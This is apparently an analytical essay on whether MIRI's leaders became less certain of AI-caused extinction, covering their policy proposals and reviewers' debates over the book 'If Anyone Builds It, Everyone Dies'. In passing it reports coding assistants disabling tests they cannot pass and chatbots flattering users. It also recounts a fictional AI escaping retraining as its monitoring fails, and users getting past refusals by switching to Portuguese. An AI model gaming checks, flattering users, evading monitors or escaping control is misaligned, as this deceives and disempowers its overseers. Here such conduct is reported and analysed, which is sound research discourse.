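Yudkowsky chose not to sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought the pause was far too little. In TIME he asked governments to shut down all large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI, and to track every GPU sold. He also wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system and to lower the cap as training methods became more efficient, but he gave no figure for it. The only exception he considered was for AI trained solely on problems in biology, and he was ready to drop that exception if it complicated matters.

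If a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, he wanted the members to be willing to destroy it by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war. In his notes of 31 March he wrote that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation, and denied that he had proposed nuclear ones. He cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, but accepted that it was extraordinary to threaten countries that had not signed the agreement. He wanted governments to announce in advance what would make them use force, because he thought a lack of clarity about this had started both world wars.

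This left little room for MIRI to ask for more later.

### The off switch

In January 2024 MIRI said its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In May, Duleba added that MIRI wanted governments and AI companies to build an "off switch", meaning international controls on computing power that could halt any dangerous AI development, along with procedures for using them quickly. They could set this up without halting any development yet.

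The off switch is a smaller demand, but it is better evidence of political realism than of lower confidence. Although it would suit someone who was unsure of the danger and wanted to wait for more evidence, Duleba was still asking for a worldwide shutdown. Duleba offered the off switch as something governments could do in the meantime, because the laws MIRI wanted did not seem close. Yudkowsky had not expected governments to adopt his proposal in 2023 either.

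*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, favoured building an off switch (the legal and technical means to restrict AI), followed by an internationally coordinated halt "at some point in the future". The team thought the three alternatives it considered all carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe: a US government project to race for control of AI, light regulation like today's, and countries sabotaging each other's AI projects. The agenda is vaguer about timing than Yudkowsky's call for an immediate moratorium, but its goal is the same.

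### Eight chips and a ban on research

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier points out that developers use tens of thousands of GPUs to train the most advanced systems. The proposal mainly adds a specific number to the limits Yudkowsky had called for in TIME.

*But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page in the book's online supplement, defends the limit. It argues that if the limit is too low, a few people will find it harder to work on interesting projects, but if it is too high, everyone dies. Nine H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect few individuals.

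On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a ban on research, a larger change that clearly expands the earlier demand. In 2023 Yudkowsky's answer to more efficient training methods was to keep lowering the cap on computing power. By 2025 he and Soares wanted to stop people from discovering such methods. They feared that researchers could study existing language models, learn something about how intelligence works and invent algorithms that need too few chips for anyone to notice.

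Collier argues that the chip limit follows from very specific beliefs, for example that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter. She reports that more mainstream safety organisations think governments could never carry out such policies, and that doing so would wreck the world economy. If Collier is right that the limit follows from those beliefs, the proposal is evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares still held them in 2025. But they give a simpler reason for the limit, which is that nobody knows how large a data centre has to be before it becomes dangerous, so they would rather guess too low.

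### One project under international control

In a blog post on 15 September 2025, the day before the book came out, MIRI rejected the single international project that some people who fear a race between AI companies would prefer. MIRI considered a project under tight international controls, with all other frontier development banned, and wrote, "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die."

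Yudkowsky had already refused to exempt governments in 2023, but his 99% estimate that July assumed that everyone would plunge ahead. In its post, MIRI still predicts extinction even without a race, so the conditional claim now explicitly covers a much more careful way of building superintelligence. However, the phrase "by far the likeliest" doesn't commit MIRI to a figure as high as 99%.

### The draft agreement

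MIRI's governance team published its most detailed demand in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

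| Amount of computation | Rule | Time 16 H100s would need at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²² FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and the coalition monitors it | About a week |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | About ten weeks |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | About two years |

Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The last column of the table helps explain this number. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, so for the largest permitted training run:

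**10²⁴ / (16 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years**

Real clusters don't run at full speed, so someone trying to break the ban on an unmonitored cluster would need even longer.

The ban on training is severe. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the permitted computation, and training GPT-4 took more than ten times the limit. The 2023 open letter would have allowed developers to keep training systems up to GPT-4's level.

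The chip limit, however, is twice the book's limit of eight. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and the book gave eight only as an example, so the difference is weak evidence that anyone's view of the danger changed.

The draft is milder than Yudkowsky's proposal in TIME on existing data centres. He wanted to shut down all the large clusters, whereas Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their chips and run existing AI models under supervision. They would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. They admit this is risky, because a country that broke the agreement could use its existing chips to try to build superintelligence quickly, whereas without any chips or factories it might need a decade or more. They accepted this risk to preserve the benefits of current AI and make the agreement easier to adopt.

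Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that reduces the computation needed to train AI. Each year, researchers have been finding ways to train an equally capable AI with about a third as much computation, so a safe limit on chips would have to shrink by the same factor. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If the trend continued, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to the level of a single home computer in roughly four years. Scher and colleagues would rather stop the research than have governments monitor home computers.

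The draft permits military force against members and non-members, much as Yudkowsky had wanted, but adds safeguards. Except in emergencies, a country must first try other measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly explain any attack, stop it once the threat has gone, and not use it to seize territory. The article on force omits Yudkowsky's call for countries to accept a risk of nuclear war.

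Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. They suggest that the United States and China begin with smaller steps, such as promising not to use AI to attack power grids and warning each other about large training runs, before negotiating binding limits. But they reject waiting for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can predict when an AI will become dangerous and the spread of chips will make a halt harder to enforce. The agreement would have no end date. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of success in alignment research and a cautious AI project under global monitoring, so MIRI's objection to a single international project concerns one built before alignment is solved.

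The governance team sounds much less certain than Yudkowsky. Scher and colleagues quote the book's thesis, but conclude that even if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%, it would be enough to justify the agreement. They call alignment "probably a difficult technical problem" and say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. Yudkowsky had written by January 2024 that present civilisation would not solve alignment even in 50 years. Scher and colleagues may have chosen milder wording to persuade governments that don't share his view, and they say they are not trying to defend their full case about alignment.

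If a 10% risk is enough to justify the agreement, as they argue, someone whose estimate had fallen from 99% to 30% could still support every article of it. MIRI's continued campaign for a halt is therefore weak evidence that its leaders remained nearly certain of extinction.

The training and chip limits were unchanged in May 2026, when MIRI published its short summary. The team also published the draft in the proceedings of an AI safety conference that July. In October MIRI updated a memo that answers the common objection that China would never cooperate. The memo collects Chinese statements in favour of international AI governance.

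### Air strikes on Canada

In October 2026 Soares said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if anyone there was trying to build superintelligence and had "a real chance of doing so". Gioino reports that he compared this to American strikes on Iranian uranium enrichment sites and said this was how a nation treats a serious problem.

The demand had not grown since 2023, though Soares's example is startling because it involves a close American ally. Soares set a narrower condition than Yudkowsky, who thought a large GPU cluster outside the agreement was reason enough for a strike. Soares was also describing something he could imagine supporting, rather than proposing a policy.

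When the podcast's host asked Soares what he would fund with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop supplying chips. That goes beyond the draft agreement, which lets factories keep making AI chips under monitoring, but he was answering a hypothetical question.

### Research, money and retirement savings

MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team in 2024, but it had begun reducing its alignment research in late 2020, so the closure mainly shows that an older pessimism persisted. An organisation can also give up on a line of research without expecting extinction. MIRI was still supporting a small amount of alignment research at the end of 2025.

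By then MIRI was raising money for different work, in its first fundraiser in six years. Its target was $6 million, with a more ambitious goal of $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered to match the first $1.6 million. MIRI expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and to end the year with $10 million in reserve. It projected a budget of about $8 million for 2026 and wanted enough money for two years, so it was $6 million short.

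MIRI planned to hire more people for communications and governance, respond faster to the news and help others raise the alarm. It also wanted to turn its general proposals into specific measures that politicians could adopt. *Announcing* (2026), MIRI's June newsletter, shows that it carried out some of these plans. MIRI's writers had started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. Soares had spoken at Harvard and at a CNBC summit for chief executives. Bourgon had appeared on Fox News and gone to Yale to debate whether governments should ban superintelligence, though a travel delay kept the other speaker away.

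These plans suggest that MIRI's leaders thought a halt was worth working for, but they don't show how likely the leaders thought a halt was. Saving enough for two years is also consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier guess that about five years remained.

MIRI also had reasons besides belief to keep its message steady. Donors who give to prevent extinction may stop if the danger seems smaller or impossible to prevent. In its appeal, MIRI told them that superintelligence would be lethal by default but the situation was not hopeless. Duleba had written in 2024 that being blunt would preserve MIRI's reputation for having "a clear and uncomplicated agenda", and a sudden change in its demands could damage that reputation. MIRI's leaders might therefore have kept the same demands even if they had become somewhat less certain, though this doesn't mean they were insincere.

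Soares's personal finances are harder to explain as campaigning. Gioino reports that Soares says he does not save for retirement, which will leave him poorer in old age if he turns out to be wrong. Gioino also reports that Soares has not paid into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for about ten years. That is weaker evidence, because he opened the account at Google, which he left in 2014, and Americans generally can't keep paying into a former employer's plan.

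A person doesn't have to be nearly certain of extinction to stop saving for retirement. Someone who gave themselves a 40% chance of reaching retirement might also prefer to spend the money now, as might someone who expected AI to make everyone rich. Soares seems to have stopped saving around 2016, years before MIRI made policy and communications its priority, so his choice is evidence that he has been worried for a long time, not that he became more worried after 2023. Starting to save again would have been better evidence that his view had changed.

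## Reviewers who compared the book with MIRI's earlier writing

MIRI's demands and conduct are poor evidence of whether its reasoning changed. Several reviewers who knew that reasoning well compared the book with Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier arguments. Clara Collier made the most detailed comparison, in Asterisk magazine in September 2025. She takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, but called the book "a regression".

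### The same conclusion about different machines

Collier says Yudkowsky developed MIRI's original argument mostly between 2005 and 2008, on mailing lists and the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. In that version, a single AI improves itself until it exceeds all of humanity combined, and its values become unrecognisable along the way, whatever its programmers intended. She thinks roughly the first two-thirds of the book presents the same argument.

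Yudkowsky used to write about AIs that people would code by hand, each with its own design. Like most AI researchers at the time, he expected little from deep learning, and he has since admitted that he was wrong to doubt neural networks for years. The book is about neural networks trained by deep learning, yet he and Soares reach the same conclusion he reached before.

Collier finds this most suspicious where the authors explain why an AI would have alien values. They infer it partly from developers growing AIs and being unable to put morals in by hand. But Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AIs by hand. By her account, he thought then that an AI's values would shift suddenly and drastically as it improved itself. She believes Soares still held this view in 2022. If that view is true, she argues, how people built the earlier, weaker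 systems makes no difference, and the authors had little reason to spend a chapter on it.

Collier adds that growing an AI might even make its values less alien, because developers train it on human writing. When chatbots have harmed people, their behaviour has usually been easy to understand. Some flatter users into dependence, for example, and flattery keeps people using the product. The book's example of an alien AI is Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 chatbot, which became jealous after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier replies that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by 2025 and that such open hostility had become extremely rare.

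Max Harms, the MIRI researcher, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He doesn't remember Yudkowsky ever arguing that the problem was an AI's values changing as it improved itself. He recalls the argument being that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand or design a process that would arrive at them. He doubts that anyone can know what Sydney's motives were. He also doesn't think current methods have solved the problem, since chatbots still encourage delusions in some users and coding assistants quietly disable tests they can't pass.

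If Harms remembers correctly, the old and new arguments share the premise that nobody knows how to give a machine the right values, whether by writing them or by training, so it would be unsurprising that they lead to the same conclusion. Another reader who defended the book described two problems. The first is that an AI that learns to think better may change its goals, even if its designers understood the original goals perfectly. This was MIRI's main worry when it expected people to design AIs carefully, and it doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since people also revise how they think. The second problem, which deep learning adds, is that developers don't know what goals they have produced. The reader said this had made Yudkowsky more pessimistic, but could not find where he had said so.

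Harms does report one change, which Yudkowsky described in a conversation a few days earlier. Yudkowsky used to emphasise that human values are fragile, so an AI that cared about love, life and happiness but not about music or freedom would still create a terrible future. He said the book doesn't emphasise this because current technology is too crude to get that close to human values. He now expects developers to get some of an AI's goals roughly right in training, but he expects the AI to pursue those goals in new situations in ways that are nothing like what the developers hoped. This view of the technology is harsher than the one he held when he wrote for Overcoming Bias, but it wasn't new in 2025. He had already argued in "AGI Ruin" in 2022 that training on exactly the right target would not produce the right goals.

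Collier also points out that the objections the authors answer in chapter five, for example that an AI might trade with people or keep them as pets, were all current in 2008. She wanted them to explain why MIRI's view still holds now that people know so much more about AI. She thinks their older writing made a consistent case, though she disagrees with it, and she advises newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. By contrast, Buck Shlegeris, who used to work with both authors, found their arguments cleaner in the book than anywhere he had seen them before, although he doesn't accept its thesis (*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, 2025).

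### Whether the argument needs an intelligence explosion

Collier's main objection is that the authors no longer defend fast takeoff, although she thinks their certainty depends on it. They say humanity will fail because it "only gets one shot at the real test". But people could learn from mistakes with weaker AIs, unless those AIs are so different from a superintelligence that studying them teaches nothing useful. She thinks only a sharp jump in ability would make them that different. She thinks humanity gets more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

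Collier counts two sentences on fast takeoff in the book's introduction. She thinks the idea needs a defence, because AI has improved quickly but along fairly predictable curves. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but Collier wrote in 2025 that it had already spent plenty of time between the two.

In the first version of her review, she made the stronger claim that the book's argument needs an "intelligence explosion" (runaway self-improvement, nicknamed "foom") and that everything later in the book depends on it. Harms quoted and answered that version.

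He agrees that MIRI has talked about intelligence explosions since its earliest days, and that Yudkowsky still thinks one is at least somewhat likely. But he says one of the most useful things he learned from the book was that the core argument doesn't need one. He goes through another reviewer's summary of the argument, by Peter Wildeford, and thinks every step up to the AI's reasons for seeking power holds no matter how fast AI improves. He guesses that Collier's real objection is to the next step, that there is only one chance to get a superintelligence's values right.

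He also denies that the argument requires a single dominant AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for the right day to act together. In the online supplement, they call it a hard question whether one AI would come to dominate.

Harms also argues that steady progress doesn't have to be slow. Collier had mentioned *AI 2027*, a forecast in which several competing AIs grow more capable over some years and people get many chances to catch them misbehaving. Harms replies that *AI 2027* extends a fairly predictable trend and still ends in an intelligence explosion that kills everyone. He thinks the people in that story had warnings and failed to act on them, and that real developers are already seeing "a steady trickle of red flags".

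Harms says Collier also misstates MIRI's view of present research. He thinks Yudkowsky considers it insufficient but not useless, and the authors call the researchers who study the insides of neural networks heroes.

In the discussion below the reply, Collier agreed that her wording had been inaccurate. Her drafts had distinguished between foom, an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity, but she "went with the most extreme formulation". The current version of her review refers to fast takeoff instead. In it, she reports that Yudkowsky responded to the earlier version by saying he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff either, though she still disagrees with him.

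*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an older forum post, distinguishes progress that is fast but continuous from progress that jumps. Suppose AI goes from average human ability to far beyond any human in one year. Progress is continuous if developers release twelve versions that year, each a little better than the last, but it jumps if one version matches the average human and the next is far beyond any human. Either could happen with or without an AI improving itself. Collier now claims that the book's case requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it, whatever causes the jump.

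Yudkowsky's argument already depended less on an intelligence explosion in 2021, two years before he wrote in TIME. In his old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that tricks like self-improvement would make fast gains possible. By the 2021 chat that MIRI published, he thought fast gains could come well before any intelligence explosion. He said he could imagine developers scaling a system up to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement.

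Hanson's own review supports Harms a little. Hanson argued against foom in his late 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, so he had reason to look for it in the new book. But *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) begins its paraphrase of the book's core arguments with a premise about values rather than speed. Hanson takes the book to argue that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances.

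### What happens to Sable overnight

Collier's best evidence for a jump is the book's extinction story. A company called Galvanic lets its AI, Sable, think for sixteen hours overnight, and "a new sort of mind begins to think". Collier says Sable wakes up with a completely new ability and desire to escape and takes over the world within months. Harms says the authors gave Sable little ability to improve itself until after it controls the planet, to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion.

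Both descriptions can be true, because an AI can jump in ability without improving itself. One commenter argued that Sable isn't very different from the AIs before it. Galvanic's engineers had combined three advances in one training run, and the commenter thought real developers had made changes about as large between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Sable's thoughts about escaping retraining weren't new either, since the authors write that researchers had seen similar thoughts in AI models in 2024. Sable was the first AI clever enough to find a plan that worked. The commenter expected reality to be somewhat more continuous than the story, but didn't think the story relied on magic.

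The commenter also corrected Collier on a detail. She had written that Sable develops its own private language for reasoning, but Galvanic's engineers had built it to reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. Another participant agreed that she was wrong, but thought a corrected version of the claim would support her argument almost as well. Later in the story, Sable's thinking changes so much that the authors compare it to the move from folk theory to science. Its abilities improve just as Galvanic's monitoring stops working. The authors explain that an alarm trained to detect thoughts about gods throwing lightning might work in both English and Spanish, but would miss someone thinking about electricity.

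Shlegeris liked this part of the book, but he thought engineers would probably increase the number of parallel processes gradually, for ordinary engineering reasons, instead of all at once. He made little of this objection because he thought a gradual increase probably wouldn't have gone well either if the company was as careless as he expects.

Collier was more concerned with how Yudkowsky and Soares explain Sable's escape. They write that companies will keep developing AI until its "deep capabilities" defeat the "shallow tricks" that constrain it. Collier objected that calling the safeguards shallow and the abilities deep assumes the conclusion. The commenter thought the book's examples justified the wording. For instance, companies had trained chatbots to refuse requests for drug recipes in English, but users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusals. Collier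 answered that supervision has also worked in many cases. She thought the failures were a good reason for care but did not prove that every future safeguard would fail.

Collier is right that the story contains something like a jump. But the authors don't present the story as a prediction, and it doesn't show that their argument needs a jump. Whether the argument needs one depends on whether there would still be only one try if AI improved in small steps.

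### Whether there is only one try without a jump

Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. People already have spacecraft and much of the knowledge they would need, but if the attempt fails, everyone dies. He argues that there is only one try because failure is global, lethal and irreversible, whether or not the problem resembles earlier ones. He agrees that practice on weaker AIs would help, and compares it to fighting easy enemies in a game before facing the final boss. But he says this practice is at easier goals and doesn't give people a second attempt at the real one.

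Collier thinks Harms assumes his conclusion by defining the "it" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. She doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could do that. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in MIRI's stories would need many slow experiments, however clever the AI. She expects a wide range of AIs that are better than human experts at most things but can't defeat everyone alone. The outcome with those AIs would depend on how people respond, whether alone or working with other AIs.

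Matthew Barnett, also in that discussion, went further and denied that there will be a single decisive AI. He expects AIs to take over more and more work and decisions, with no clear moment at which people lose control. Developers could release imperfect systems, see what goes wrong and fix the next version, as they did after Sydney. He compared this to genetic engineering. If parents could have slightly more capable children in each generation, the enhanced people might eventually run most companies and governments, but there would be no single day when someone created "the superhuman".

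Other participants answered that a gradual loss of control might be no easier to reverse. One pointed out that the stock market had come to depend on AI within five years, and that this was already an argument against stopping it. Society could pass a point of no return long before any AI openly took power. Another thought aligned systems would have to outcompete misaligned ones after both had become too clever for people to correct. Although Barnett's picture gives people more opportunities to learn, the risk of failure also accumulates. If AI companies release twenty generations of AI, and each has a 5% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of avoiding such harm every time is only about 36%.

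The philosopher Will MacAskill, in a passage that another commenter quoted, cites Paul Christiano's distinction between two claims. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first try that could kill them, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He says Yudkowsky often switches between the two claims.

The difference is easier to see with a formula. Let f be the chance that alignment would fail on the critical try without any practice on weaker AIs. Suppose developers get k rounds of practice, and each round removes a share t of the remaining chance of failure. Then:

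**chance of failure on the critical try = f × (1 − t)ᵏ**

The numbers below are invented. In each case there is only one critical try, and f is 98%.

| Rounds of practice | Share of the remaining risk each round removes | Chance of failure on the critical try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 98% |
| 5 | 1% | about 93% |
| 5 | 5% | about 76% |
| 5 | 20% | about 32% |
| 20 | 1% | about 80% |

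Harms is therefore right that "only one try" can hold without a jump, but it isn't enough to justify near-certainty, as Collier correctly argues. With five rounds of practice, the chance of failure stays at 95% or more only if each round removes less than about 0.6% of the remaining risk.

A sharp jump would keep the risk high, because developers would get few rounds of practice on systems like the dangerous one. Even without a jump, practice could teach them little if weaker AIs behave well only because they can't yet win. Harms raises this possibility, but says it's hard to tell whether the first dangerous superintelligence will be very similar to current models. He says this uncertainty makes him more worried and doesn't change whether AI is dangerous. It should still affect how certain anyone is that practice will fail.

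Yudkowsky also has a reason for pessimism that doesn't depend on how AI develops. By January 2024 he thought academic institutions couldn't tell real alignment work from bogus work, so more years of practice would do little good. Harms imagines him replying to Collier that people will die even after a decade of smooth progress because "our civilization is too inadequate". This claim could replace fast takeoff in the argument, but it is a judgement about people and institutions, which may change. Collier makes a related point about *AI 2027*, where humanity fails for plausible human reasons and might have done better.

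The earlier *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that the slower a takeoff people expect, the less they should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance and the more on helping governments and companies steer a stream of new technology. Yudkowsky replies there that progress may look smooth in hindsight, once people know what to measure, but not to those living through it. If he is right, continuous progress could still catch developers unprepared.

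Collier and Harms ended closer together than they began. Collier wrote that without a discontinuity, the authors' case might be plausible, but she couldn't see how it could be certain. Harms liked that line and agreed that the book fails to show that death is certain if people build superintelligence. He noted that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

### Traces of the older framework

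Another reviewer, writing for people who already knew these debates, thought Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to change how they argue and only partly succeeded. They used to assume a fairly sudden foom and to describe an AI's values as a utility function, a single scale on which it ranks every possible outcome. In the book they try to use a much broader framework, closer to that of mainstream AI researchers, but the reviewer thought they "keep sounding" as if they were still thinking in the old one.

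The reviewer sees this in how the authors think about values. Someone who imagines an AI's values as a utility function picked from all the possible ones will expect them to be alien, because hardly any resemble human values. Some researchers prefer shard theory, which describes values as many separate drives that form during learning and matter in different situations. The reviewer thinks this is closer to how both people and present AIs acquire their values. An AI with conflicting drives would have to settle the conflicts as it grew more capable, and some ways of doing so might turn out well for people. The reviewer doesn't think either description is wrong, but believes the authors' choice influences their guesses and that they don't point this out.

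It also seems to influence how Yudkowsky and Soares measure progress. In the supplement, they write that in seventy years scientists have made only a little progress towards understanding intelligence well enough to craft it. This reminded the reviewer of an old estimate by Hanson, who had asked a few AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human-level AI in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, and at that rate the rest would take between 180 and 380 years. But they were measuring progress in their own kind of research, while neural network researchers were starting to move much faster with a different approach. The reviewer suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are making the same mistake about alignment by counting only the kind of theory MIRI used to work on.

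The reviewer also thinks takeoff speed still matters more than the authors admit. In the reviewer's view, an AI that became godlike within days of reaching human level could almost certainly defeat humanity. If AI took ten years to go from human level to clearly but not dramatically smarter than everyone, the reviewer thinks it probably couldn't, because people would have used other AIs to strengthen their defences. Speed also affects how likely people are to get a useful warning. The reviewer sees a better than 50% chance that some alarming event will significantly change AI policy, but would put it at about 5% under MIRI's old picture of foom.

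This reviewer expects a takeoff fast enough that the authors will look overconfident but not foolish. This criticism is milder than Collier's, and it allows for a real change in the argument. It may also explain why the change had little effect on their conclusion. If they adopted a framework that allows for slow progress and mixed motives but still judged each step by their older assumptions, they would have had little reason to become less certain.

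Shlegeris noticed a change in a different premise. When he worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, he understood them to be arguing that someone would build superintelligence in a world much like the present one, because weaker AIs would have little effect before then. He allows that he may have misunderstood them, but he made the same argument himself until about 2020. In his reading of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares now argue that the world may have changed a great deal by the time someone builds superintelligence, with powerful AI in use for years and researchers far more experienced, but that none of this will be enough to save anyone.

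If Shlegeris understood them correctly, Yudkowsky and Soares now claim more than they used to, and so have to show that superintelligence would be fatal in many different worlds rather than only in one like today's. Shlegeris thinks the book offers almost no support for this, and says they often switch between the title's claim and a version limited to present techniques. Harms agrees that the limited version isn't enough, since what matters is how good people are at alignment when someone builds a superintelligence.

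### Why these comparisons say little about 2023

Nearly all these reviewers compare the book with something much older than the TIME article. Collier goes back to 2005–2008, and Harms replies mostly about the same period. Shlegeris compares the book with what he thought around 2020. MacAskill contrasts the steady progress he expects with an old essay in which Yudkowsky considered a leap within "days or seconds". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) starts from the "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022. None of Collier, Harms, Shlegeris or the reviewer who saw traces of the old framework compares the book with Yudkowsky's statements of 2023.

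Their longer view is still useful because it shows that some apparent changes predate the book. By 2021 Yudkowsky's argument already relied less on self-improvement, though anyone who compared the book only with the 2008 debate might conclude that he had recently stopped relying on it. His TIME article did not argue for an intelligence explosion, so Collier's complaint that the book barely defends fast takeoff would also apply to that article.

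## Reviewers on whether the book earns its certainty

Other reviewers asked whether the book's arguments justify its confidence, whatever MIRI had argued before. Most of those who take the danger seriously thought Yudkowsky and Soares claimed too much. Their own estimates of the danger ranged from "probably" to well under one in ten, and some of them still want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence.

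### Adding "probably"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepted nearly all of the book's claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In his *Book Review*, he says he would only add the word "probably" before "dies".

The word "probably" makes a large difference because it covers any chance above one half. Someone who put the chance of death at 60% could use it, and would be giving humanity a 40% chance of survival, compared with 1% under Yudkowsky's estimate of 99%.

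Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the authors "indeed overconfident" and says he thinks alignment is somewhat less difficult than they do. He sees a major source of hope in the time AI is spending between the ability of a village idiot and Einstein's, which he expects to last years rather than decades. He thinks people could do a lot even in months if they used them well. He also defends the authors because he thinks that people should say what they believe and that the book's arguments don't rely on the excess confidence.

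He is less certain and also asks for less. He isn't convinced that a worldwide ban is the only way to survive, so he does not call for one now. He wants governments to build the ability to agree on a treaty and enforce it later if needed, which is close to MIRI's off switch. He went further when he signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz says nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying is very low.

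Collier reports that the blogger Scott Alexander also recommended the book to general readers, though he was much less certain of its main premise. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander worried that the extinction story sounds like science fiction and depends too much on one technical advance, running many AI processes in parallel.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with about 90% of the book. He disputed some steps in the reasoning but thought the conclusions were overdetermined, meaning that more than one argument leads to them. A claim supported in this way can be more certain than any single argument for it. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, and either would be enough, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. But the book's main steps must all hold, because everyone dies only if the AI wants something incompatible with human life and also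 wins.

### A statement of support

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, tried to show how many LessWrong users agreed with the book. Supporters of his *Statement of Support for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* say they think the book's thesis is "likely, or at least all-too-plausibly right", want the book to become a bestseller, and respect MIRI's work. He modelled the statement on the 2023 statement on extinction risk that the heads of the AI companies signed.

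Shapira's first statement of the book's thesis seems to have used a probability of 15%, because one reader asked why he had chosen that rather than 80% or 95%. The reader called it an "absurd statement of the book's thesis", which was plainly much stronger. Shapira replaced it with the book's own wording but kept "all-too-plausibly", and another reader said they could not tell what probability that implied.

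People who thought about the statement gave very different figures.

- One wrote that the title is "more true than not" and put their p(doom) at about 60%. They thought the best known safety techniques might take 10 to 15 points off, and that another 5 might go if fairly clever AIs refused to build successors they could not align. That would leave 40% to 45%.
- One saw a chance of more than 80% that a superintelligence would take over if developers gave an AI the abilities of today's models plus a bright twelve-year-old's competence at everything else. This person expected most such futures to be bad, but allowed that people might survive without any control over their lives, like stray dogs.
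- One was "basically on the fence". They put the chance of an AI takeover at 45% and the chance of human extinction after a takeover at 30%, which makes about 13.5% for extinction by that route.

Support for the statement is therefore poor evidence of near-certainty, even among readers of the forum Yudkowsky founded. The last of these readers also separates two outcomes that the book's title combines, since someone can expect AI to take control and still doubt that it would kill everybody.

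One critic objected to collecting support at all. They feared that a growing list of supporters would persuade people by its length, and would have preferred a poll on exact quotations from the book. Shapira replied that he only wanted to make existing opinions visible. He added a poll in the comments, but it used his own summary of the thesis.

### Piper's five premises

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, agrees with about half of what he and Soares say. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she writes that the book "ends up proving a fair bit less than what it states". She says Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length for three premises but barely defend two others they rely on.

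| Premise | How the authors treat it | Piper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to | They argue for it | Agrees |
| It would almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect | They argue for it | Unsure before reading the book, and still unsure |
| All existing plans to prevent extinction are doomed | They argue for it | Agrees that alignment is unsolved, but not that they have proved the rest |
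| Nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the power to pursue long-term goals | They mostly assume it | Not established |
| Waiting for more warning signs makes no sense | They mostly assume it | Not established |

She supports the premise about power with the example of a parent and a small child. A small child who spills superglue cannot understand how a parent worked out what happened, and a child's plan to lock a parent in a room will fail for reasons the child never considered. She thinks a superintelligence would see human plans to trap it much as the parent sees the child's plan.

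Piper first doubts the book's claims about what the AI would want. She agrees that companies often fail to make chatbots behave as they wish, but an AI asked for 2 + 2 says 4 every time, so training does produce some reliable behaviour. She answers "I mean, maybe" to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a good outcome requires solving a much harder problem than getting reliable behaviour of that kind.

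She thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about whether a superintelligence needs long-term goals. Many people picture a much better ChatGPT that helps cure cancer but has no plans of its own. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* similarly complains that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things.

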